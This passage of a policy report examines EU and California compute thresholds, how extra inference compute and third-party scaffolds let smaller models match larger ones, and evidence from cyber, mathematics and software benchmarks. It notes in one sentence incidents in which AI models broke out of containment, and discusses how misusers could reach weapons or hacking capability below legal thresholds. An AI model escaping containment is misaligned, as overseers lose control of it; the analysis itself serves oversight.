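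Matching the misuser is a sensible standard, but it makes the inference budget depend on who the developer thinks the misuser is. In the test reports it reviewed, the Future of Life Institute found flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and results for five attempts per task in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Five attempts are enough for some tasks. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in five has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, that chance falls to 0.5%, but somebody who can make a thousand attempts and recognise a success has a 63% chance. A developer that pictured an amateur with little time would stop at five attempts, but it should allow more if it pictured a well-funded criminal group.

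The Code's legal weight is limited too. A provider is presumed to comply only if it follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research.

### Advice to raise the threshold

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, released six outside studies on these rules in October 2025 (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). The one on compute, *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), has no official endorsement.

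They think training compute is still the best proxy available before deployment, but that it is getting weaker. The causes they list include test-time compute, synthetic data and self-play, in which a model learns from its own attempts. They also point to R1, a reasoning model for which DeepSeek used about 20% of the training compute after pre-training, and admit that they probably would not have foreseen this a year earlier.

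They recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, with reviews twice a year. They argue that a threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 would include too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. As an alternative, they suggest setting the threshold relative to the most advanced models, for instance at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25.

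Erben and colleagues give reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms make a given amount of compute more productive, which is a reason to lower it. The regulator's limited capacity to test models is a reason to raise it, and society's adaptation to AI may be another. In a statement published in *AI Act Documents*, the people who drafted the Code's safety chapter say they assumed that a similar number of providers, only about 5 to 15, would have systemic-risk duties, and they question whether 10^25 still fits that purpose.

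The case for raising the threshold depends heavily on the Commission's power to designate models below it. Erben and colleagues argue that this power means the threshold does not need to be perfect. But if the threshold were 10^26, developers would no longer have to notify the Commission about models between 10^25 and 10^26, and the Commission would have to find every worrying one itself. Raising the threshold is reasonable only if someone is actively looking for those models.

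Their advice on catching false compute reports might help here. They suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, since the developer may have understated the figure. An honest developer's model could also be flagged because it reasons for a long time or works in a good scaffold. The suspicion of cheating would then be wrong, but the model's performance would still be a good reason to consider designation.

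### What the Commission has done so far

The Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted on 29 May 2026, amended other parts of the Act and postponed the rules on high-risk systems, but Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations in the consolidated text of July. The guidelines also appear to be unchanged, since the Commission's page for them, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), carries the original date of 18 July 2025.

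There is no official confirmation that the Commission has designated any model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Such a decision should become public, because *Article 52*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

The scientific panel, whose alerts can start a designation, has existed only since June 2026. Its early work has concerned companies already well known to regulators. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that panel members contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models broke out of containment. At that meeting, on 23 November, the panel was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations.

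Staff may be the tighter limit. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had 36 people in its evaluation unit just before its powers took effect in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November, several civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asks the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including compute figures and evaluation results. Designating a smaller model would take more work than checking a declaration, because the provider would not have sent one and the AI Office would have to notice the model and gather the evidence itself.

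## Experiments that trade training compute for inference compute

How much capability these laws leave out depends on how far a model can improve without changes to its weights. Researchers have studied this since at least 2023, mostly through long reasoning and repeated sampling. Extra inference compute makes up for a large shortfall in training compute on some tasks and adds almost nothing on others.

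### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

- chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three hundred give 95%. If each attempt has no chance of success, more attempts won't help.

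A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems, mixes problems with very different values of p. Ten attempts are enough for most of the problems that the model solves one time in ten, and a hundred attempts are enough for most of those it solves one time in a hundred. If the benchmark has about as many problems at each level, every tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly the same number of solved problems. In many measured curves, success does rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same shape from a mathematical model of reasoning as a random path through learned skills. Success therefore keeps rising as compute is added, but each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last.

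In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let two Llama 3 models make 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets of mathematics and programming problems. They also let DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, make 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. The DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best system of the time solved 43% in a single attempt.

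To estimate success with fewer attempts, they drew N answers to each problem, counted the C correct ones and calculated the chance that k answers picked at random would include at least one correct answer. For example, if two of ten answers are correct, five picked at random will include a correct one 78% of the time.

Some cheap models gained a lot from repeated attempts. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 with five attempts per issue, compared with 26.7% for $51 with one attempt per issue from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 7.1% of competitive programming problems with 10,000 attempts at each, up from 0.02% with one. But eight models from the Pythia family solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts, probably because their training included less code.

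### Recognising the right answer

The formula gives the chance that at least one of the answers is correct, but someone still has to find that answer. Picking one at random succeeds with probability p, the same as a single attempt. Programmers can run tests and mathematicians can use a proof checker such as Lean, so for them a correct answer among ten thousand is nearly as good as a correct answer on the first try.

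Without such a tool, most of the benefit disappears. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. When they tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote and with a reward model, their best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. Majority voting fails because a wrong answer can be more common than the right one. If the model reaches the right answer in 1% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 30%, more attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win.

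Imperfect checkers also cause problems. Suppose a model is right once in a thousand attempts, and the tests accept 1% of wrong answers. In 100,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones pass, so only about 9% of the answers that pass are right. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results for the same code, and that in the competitive programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that were supposed to be correct.

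Newer models gain less from making many separate attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, splitting the budget raised average success only from 67.3% to 70.1%. The gain was smaller for more recent models on all five benchmarks compared, and on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, three of the newest models did worse when the budget was split. These models already try, check and retry within a single attempt, so starting again mostly discards their progress.

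### The first estimate of an exchange rate

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson studied how five techniques trade training compute against inference compute in a 2023 report for Epoch AI. The techniques included repeated sampling, step-by-step reasoning and the look-ahead search used by game-playing programs. For each one, they estimated how much extra compute of one kind a developer would need to save a given amount of the other without losing performance. With AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for competitive programming, about 30 times more inference compute made up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

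In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Villalobos and Atkinson warned that techniques and tasks vary too much for a precise figure. As a rule of thumb, they estimated that each technique can reduce either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten, while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Combining techniques could save a factor of 100 to 1,000, but rarely more, because many of them work in similar ways. The exception was tasks where answers are easy to check and failure does little harm. For these, they thought a developer could usefully run a million times more inference and reduce training compute by a factor of a thousand. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify, but named hacking and chip design as possible ones.

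These rates compare multiples of compute, not absolute amounts. The example model from earlier took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so training it with ten times more would take about another 10^25 FLOP. Giving it 30 times more inference on one 1,000-token answer takes 6 × 10^15 FLOP, roughly two billion times less. For a handful of important tasks, extra inference therefore takes much less compute than extra training. For a company with millions of customers, though, a thirtyfold increase on every answer could easily take more compute than the extra training. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that AI companies would sell the public economical versions of their models and reserve more capable versions with heavy inference for in-house use or a few customers.

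At the time, users either asked for step-by-step reasoning or didn't, so Epoch AI could not say how its benefit grew with compute. That changed in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which reasoned at length before answering and did better when it had more compute for each problem. Ord reports that OpenAI soon demonstrated o1's successor, o3, using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. Epoch AI still warns about limits. *Train once, deploy many*, its later article, says the trade works only within a span of often a few factors of ten before returns diminish.

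### Spending the same compute better

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for better ways to use compute than drawing hundreds of independent answers. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 questions from MATH, which they sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. They then compared two methods. In one, the model repeatedly revised its own answer. In the other, a second model scored each step of a solution, and a search program continued from the steps with the best scores.

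Easy questions did best with revision alone, presumably because the first answer was usually close. Hard questions tended to need a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. By matching the mixture to the difficulty, Snell and colleagues could beat 256 independent attempts with only 64. They did not count the considerable compute their set-up used to work out how hard each question was.

They also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. For a fair comparison, both had to use the same total compute. A model with M times the parameters needs M times the compute in training and again in every answer, if the amount of training data stays the same. The developer of the smaller model can put everything it saves on training into inference. By the usual formulas for training and inference compute, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute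 by:

- M + 3 × (M − 1) × (training tokens ÷ inference tokens)

The last ratio makes a big difference. With M = 14 and 0.16 inference tokens for every training token, the smaller model could use about 258 times more inference compute per answer, and it generally beat the larger one on easy and medium questions. With 22 inference tokens for every training token, as for a busy commercial service, it could use only about 16 times more, and its advantage mostly shrank to the easy questions. Extra inference did little on the hardest questions at either ratio. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are not "1-to-1 exchangeable".

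In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that if performance grows with inference, someone who wants to misuse AI and needs high performance on just a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons, can get it from more models.

Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune PaLM 2 before it could revise its answers and judge the steps in a solution. Even then, without a safeguard, the revision model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones. Developers now train reasoning models to find and correct their own mistakes, which takes training compute, so part of the apparent gain from inference compute comes from better training.

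A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reports much larger substitutions. With a well-chosen method, a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems, and a model with seven billion beat both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on those problems and on a harder competition set. These results are narrow because the best method depended heavily on the model, the problem and the reward model that scored the steps. The small models also relied on that reward model, which itself required training.

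### Success against token budget

The 2024 experiments used models and problems that are now outdated. More recent experiments measure how an AI agent's success rate on a long task rises with the number of tokens it may use.

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a security company, published results from their private hacking exercises. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes runs of up to 50 million tokens. The newest models could make use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers usually allowed, and each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained much less and tended to level off early, because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. An average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10,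 so the cost would deter very few attackers.

McFadyen and colleagues then tried the same approach on other kinds of work. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with up to 30 million tokens per attempt. They also added data from two sets of cyber tests that covered some other models. They used one simple scaffold throughout and let the models submit answers repeatedly. They counted a curve as still rising if, at the rate seen near the limit, a tenfold increase in tokens would add at least one percentage point.

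| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Does the curve flatten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Yes, for all six models, within the usual budget |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | For some models |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | No, it still rises for all six |
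| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Early for the two oldest models, mostly not for later ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | For most models, well above the usual budget |
| AISI's short hacking exercises | – | 50 million | – | No, it still rises for all ten |
| The Last Ones (a long simulated network attack) | – | 100 million | – | For two of the five models |

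The gains in the table depend on the size of the usual budget. Software tasks look unresponsive to extra tokens because testers already allow millions for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that success on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

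The table also supports the point about checkers. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that were told after each submission whether it was right gained 25 points from trying again, compared with 9 points for models that weren't told. Outside a test, nobody can provide this feedback on a question whose answer is unknown. On HealthBench, models hardly gained from more tokens even when they were told their scores. Medical advice may depend more on a model's knowledge than on how long it works, although McFadyen and colleagues caution that their scaffold or the automated grader could also explain the result.

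AISI has expressed the cyber results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The longest task in AISI's cyber suite is 12 hours, according to another AISI post, so the 14-hour estimate is somewhat beyond what the tasks can measure directly. A separate test, The Last Ones, is consistent with the general pattern. It would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

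Long tasks need large token budgets partly because they contain more work. In data from AISI, and in data on software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can handle, the tokens a model needed grew almost in proportion to the time a human would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task would take billions. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that this differs from a model using more reasoning to do better on a fixed task. A person also types more when writing a longer program, without becoming more capable. The distinction matters for an exchange rate between training and inference compute, because stopping an agent halfway through a long task only hides what it could already do. A better-trained model might still need most of those tokens,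 so they don't substitute for training.

According to METR (2026), evaluators usually raise the token limit until success stops improving and report the score there. METR's own 2025 study of time horizons used limits high enough for success to level off. But this method doesn't work when success keeps rising with the limit, as it did in AISI's hacking exercises. AISI accepts that the rise it saw may not hold for all software tasks, and the tiny gain on SWE-Bench Pro above 16 million tokens suggests the same. On very long software projects, success may level off only at a much higher limit. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

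### A hundred thousand dollars on one problem

Most tests are limited to tens of dollars per attempt. In 2026, Anthropic spent far more on a single cryptography problem, and the result shows what a large budget can achieve when someone can check the answer.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers had proposed it as a US standard that would withstand quantum computers, and it had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an improved key-recovery attack that effectively halves the key size. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for the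 model. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

The work cost about 10,000 times as much as an average run in AISI's hacking exercises. Several copies of Mythos worked in parallel with access to mathematical software and published research. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work. Extra attempts can make this kind of lucky success more likely. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and gave mostly organisational advice.

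The attack was easy to check because it runs as a program. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), confirms that the code runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that HAWK's designers had published as a challenge. The post also describes the attack as extending well-known tools without fundamentally new mathematics. This fits the experiments, where extra inference helps most with problems already within a model's reach.

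Anthropic had a harder time with a second result, an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Finding it cost about as much as the first result, and Mythos produced a billion tokens in the process. Mythos at first responded that no improvement was possible, and a researcher had to tell it to keep looking for new ideas. It found the attack in a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure it was correct, because the attack takes far too much computation to run.

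Generating a billion tokens with a model of 10^12 active parameters takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula, which is one fifty-thousandth of California's training-compute threshold. The parameter count is an assumption, since Anthropic has not said how large Mythos is, and processing earlier text would add to the total.

The HAWK example doesn't show how much inference compute it takes to make up for less training compute, because Anthropic did not report what Mythos would have found for $1,000, or whether a weaker model could have found the same attack for $1 million.

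### Better models gain more from extra inference

A model below a legal threshold can catch up with one above it only if extra inference helps it enough, and larger or newer models often benefit more. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took about nine times more training compute. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token of reasoning. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. The smaller model could catch up on some work, but on the harder benchmarks it tended to fall further behind as both models reasoned for longer.

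AISI similarly found that one recent model gained more from a larger token budget than older models did. Its time horizon on cyber tasks rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours when its budget grew from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, newer models did better mainly because they solved harder problems and solved them more reliably, and only sometimes because they used fewer tokens.

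A better model can also make a large token budget unnecessary. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest narrow cyber tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. So a capability that needs a large budget this year may need only an ordinary one next year, and tests with a large budget give early warning of it.

Scores also plateau as models use more inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared the ten best models at each token budget and found that scores levelled off in every half-year period he examined, though later models could usually use more tokens before levelling off. The blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, argues that one long attempt usually reaches a plateau but that a series of fresh attempts can keep adding successes. That should work wherever a checker exists, though the sampling formula implies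 that it would take a lot of inference compute.

These plateaus are the main objection to the most worrying estimate in this debate. Ord suggested in early 2025 that someone might take a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, give it 10,000 times more inference compute, and match the performance of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla replies that the amount of training sets an upper limit on a model's performance, and that exceeding this limit requires more training. His evidence comes from benchmarks of questions and fairly short tasks, so it is weak evidence about an agent that works for days with a reliable checker. But Ord also acknowledged that many techniques stop helping well before a factor of 10,000.

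### A defensible exchange rate

Researchers have proposed several exchange rates, which roughly agree. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. His later report gives a range of threefold to tenfold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate how far the trade can go in total and find that it goes further for mathematics and coding.

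| Estimate | Extra inference per task | Training compute it replaces | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | somewhat over 10 times | 10 times | general rule of thumb |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | tasks with a cheap check |
| Snell and colleagues | 63 to 258 times | 14 times | easy and medium competition mathematics |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times | most tasks |
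| Pistillo and Villalobos | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | mathematics and coding |
| Ord | 10 times | 3 to 10 times | general rule of thumb |
| Ruiloba Portilla | 14 to 25 times | 10 times | graduate-level science questions |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ord's figures draw on Villalobos and Atkinson, and Villalobos also co-wrote the 2025 paper. Snell and colleagues' figures are the budgets they allowed the smaller model, which may have needed less.

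Ruiloba Portilla's estimate uses newer data but also has problems. He found that models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300. He calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. He also compared models from different companies and dates, so better training methods may account for some of the difference. And he counted tokens instead of FLOP. A model with less training usually has fewer parameters and uses less compute for each token, so the increase in inference compute would be smaller than his figure suggests.

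These experiments suggest that a model trained with a tenth as much compute as a similar model needs 10 to 100 times as much inference on each task to match it, with about 25 times as a middle estimate. For example, if a model trained with 10^25 FLOP normally reasons for 30,000 tokens on a hard problem, it would need between 300,000 and 3 million tokens to match a similar model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

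This rate holds for mathematics, programming and science questions with definite answers, provided the model already solves such problems some of the time. It generally seems safe to rely on when training compute falls short by up to a factor of 100. Where a program can check every answer, extra inference compute may make up for a shortfall of up to a factor of 1,000, although the evidence for that comes mostly from older techniques. For problems far beyond a model's ability, and for work such as the medical questions in HealthBench, extra inference compute improved results so little that no rate would be meaningful.

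Long cyber tasks are probably similar to programming in this respect, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. But nobody has directly measured the rate at which inference compute can replace training compute on these tasks. AISI's curves compare models by release date and token budget, and calculating the rate would also require each model's training compute.

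## Agent systems built by third parties on other companies' models

Most of the experiments on inference compute kept the scaffold (the software around the model) simple. Companies that sell AI agents put much of their effort into scaffolds, and many of them don't train their own models. A good scaffold can greatly improve a model's performance and reduce the number of tokens the model uses.

### How a scaffold works

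An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, or "harness". *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, defines the scaffold as the part that selects the model's input, carries out the actions the model outputs and determines when to stop.

In the example of the web shop that charges some customers twice, the scaffold first sends the model the builder's instructions, a list of tools and the user's complaint. The instructions might require the model to run the shop's tests before finishing and forbid it to touch the live payment service. The model replies with a request to search the code for the word "charge". Because the model can only write text, the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text it sends next.

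The model reads the payment code and generates a hypothesis that customers whose connection drops are sending the same order again. It writes a plan to reproduce the fault, repair it and run the tests, and the scaffold saves the plan in a file. The model then writes a test that submits one order twice. The scaffold runs it and returns two charges, which supports the hypothesis. The model changes the code to refuse a second charge for the same order number, but another test fails because refunds use that number too, so the model has to revise the code and the scaffold has to run the tests again.

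After a hundred such steps, the text may be longer than the model can take in. Many scaffolds then have the model summarise the earlier steps and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. If the summary leaves out the problem with refunds, the model may break them again. The builder can also add a second agent, often another copy of the same model, to look for mistakes in the repair. This reviewer typically sees only the files and messages that the scaffold passes on, not the first agent's reasoning. Work stops when the tests pass or the agents reach a limit on time or money.

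Without the scaffold, the model could only have guessed at the cause from the user's description.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to express such improvements in training compute. An evaluator measures the benchmark score of a model trained with compute C, adds the tool, prompt or scaffold, and measures again. The evaluator then estimates the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach the new score without the addition. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C.

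Toolformer, for example, was a model trained with about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP and then fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. On those tests, the gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning took roughly 0.1% of the original training compute, far below the one-third that the European Commission uses as its criterion for treating a company that modifies a model as a new provider. Toolformer gained almost nothing on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

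These are some of the 2023 estimates, which mostly concern models that are now very old:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost, as a share of the original | Inference cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (several tools) | over 20 on three kinds of test | about 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT (a web browser) | over 13 on long-form questions | about 0.01% | 1 |
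| Retrieval of similar text from a database | over 43 on one text-prediction set, lower on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on some others | none | 5 to 50 |
| A prompt to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | about 10 |
| LATS (an agent that searches through possible actions) | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 |

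If the estimate is taken at face value, a scaffold that helps as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would let a model trained with 10^25 FLOP match one at California's threshold of 10^26, but only on the benchmark used for the estimate. Extra training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, while a tool that a scaffold provides, such as a calculator, helps mainly with one kind of task.

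The figure for LATS also combines the effect of the scaffold's design with the effect of extra inference compute. LATS used about 80 times more inference compute to make up for a tenfold difference in training compute. Judging by the later experiments, long reasoning or repeated sampling might have done as much with 10 to 100 times more inference compute, so the scaffold's design may have added little. Extra inference compute can't explain Toolformer's gain, because Toolformer used no more of it.

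Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the figures are minimums, because a small model with tools might beat a larger one by any margin. They could not calculate the gain for some scaffolds, such as one that let GPT-4 operate laboratory equipment and synthesise chemicals, because no amount of training would let a model do this without the equipment.

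### The same model in different scaffolds

More recent studies have compared scaffolds directly, and the largest differences are on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold carries forward notes selected by the model. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. At the same reasoning setting, the adapter raised the score from 54.8% to 99.9% and cut the cost of the test from $40,705 to $18,817, presumably because the model no longer had to repeat the same reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same two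 changes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The changes raised its score to 38.3%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report that their third-party scaffold, Schema, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4%. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. Part of the gain came from rerunning games. If a game scored below 80, they ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

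Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler scaffold. It wrote every move to a log file and gave Claude Opus 5 basic tools for searching the log and running scripts. The model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. Opus 5's official score, in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), was 30.16%, although on a different set of games. The choice of games can affect scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one. But the choice of games probably doesn't explain most of a 70-point difference.

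A builder who has seen the games can also tailor a scaffold to them. In tests with Duke University that The Decoder reported, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made scaffold scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize leaves such scaffolds out of its official ranking because it wants to measure the model's general ability, not the ingenuity of scaffold builders. That makes sense for a test of general intelligence, but someone who wants an agent for one job, such as breaking into a particular kind of server, needs only a scaffold that works for that job.

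Researchers have found smaller but still large differences on other tasks. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on software repair, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a project that compares agents. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) covers simulated customer service, and *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests whether agents follow a bank's conduct rules.

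| Model | Task | Worse scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | software repairs | SWE-agent, 33.6% | PatchPilot, 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HAL comparison | HAL Generalist, 34% | SWE-agent, 68% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | HAL comparison | HAL Generalist, 12% | SWE-agent, 46% |
| GPT-4o | customer service, 15 tasks | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | banking rules, 156 cases | rules available only by search, 82.1% | reviewer added, 93.6% |
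| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public games | official, 13.3% | Schema, 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | standard, 54.8% | provider adapter, 99.9% |

The table over-represents large gaps, and some of them are partly due to chance. The gap for GPT-4o is four tasks out of 15. When the experimenters reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an identical set-up, its score changed by two tasks.

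*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a much larger test, found that the scaffold had almost no effect on success. Three open-weight models attempted 642 software tasks in three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in which attempts succeeded, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of task 32%. The model's share was probably small because the three models were fairly close in ability. One model, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the others. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in the plainest scaffold and 1.3 million in another.

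More elaborate scaffolds aren't reliably better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* gives an example from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

Researchers also disagree about whether the best model in one scaffold is the best in another. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which the rankings reversed, while *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites one of more than 70 in which they stayed stable. The answer seems to depend on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between rankings from different scaffolds ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, with wide margins of error. It also found that a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many it solves. A safety test that used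 only one scaffold could therefore miss a dangerous skill even if its overall score was accurate.

### Whether the gains fade

Model developers can train the skills a scaffold supplies into the model itself, which removes the builder's advantage. This happened with prompts that told models to reason step by step, which current models do unprompted. Davidson and colleagues had already found smaller gains from such prompts in newer models, though on different tests.

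Scores on software repairs follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results ranged over 20 points depending on the scaffold, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. The range is narrower only partly because high scores leave less room for improvement. Moving from the worst scaffold to the best removed 30% of the older model's failures but only 16% of the newer models' failures. The 16% may be too high, because the lowest score belongs to Opus 4 and at least one of the higher scores belongs to the later Opus 4.5.

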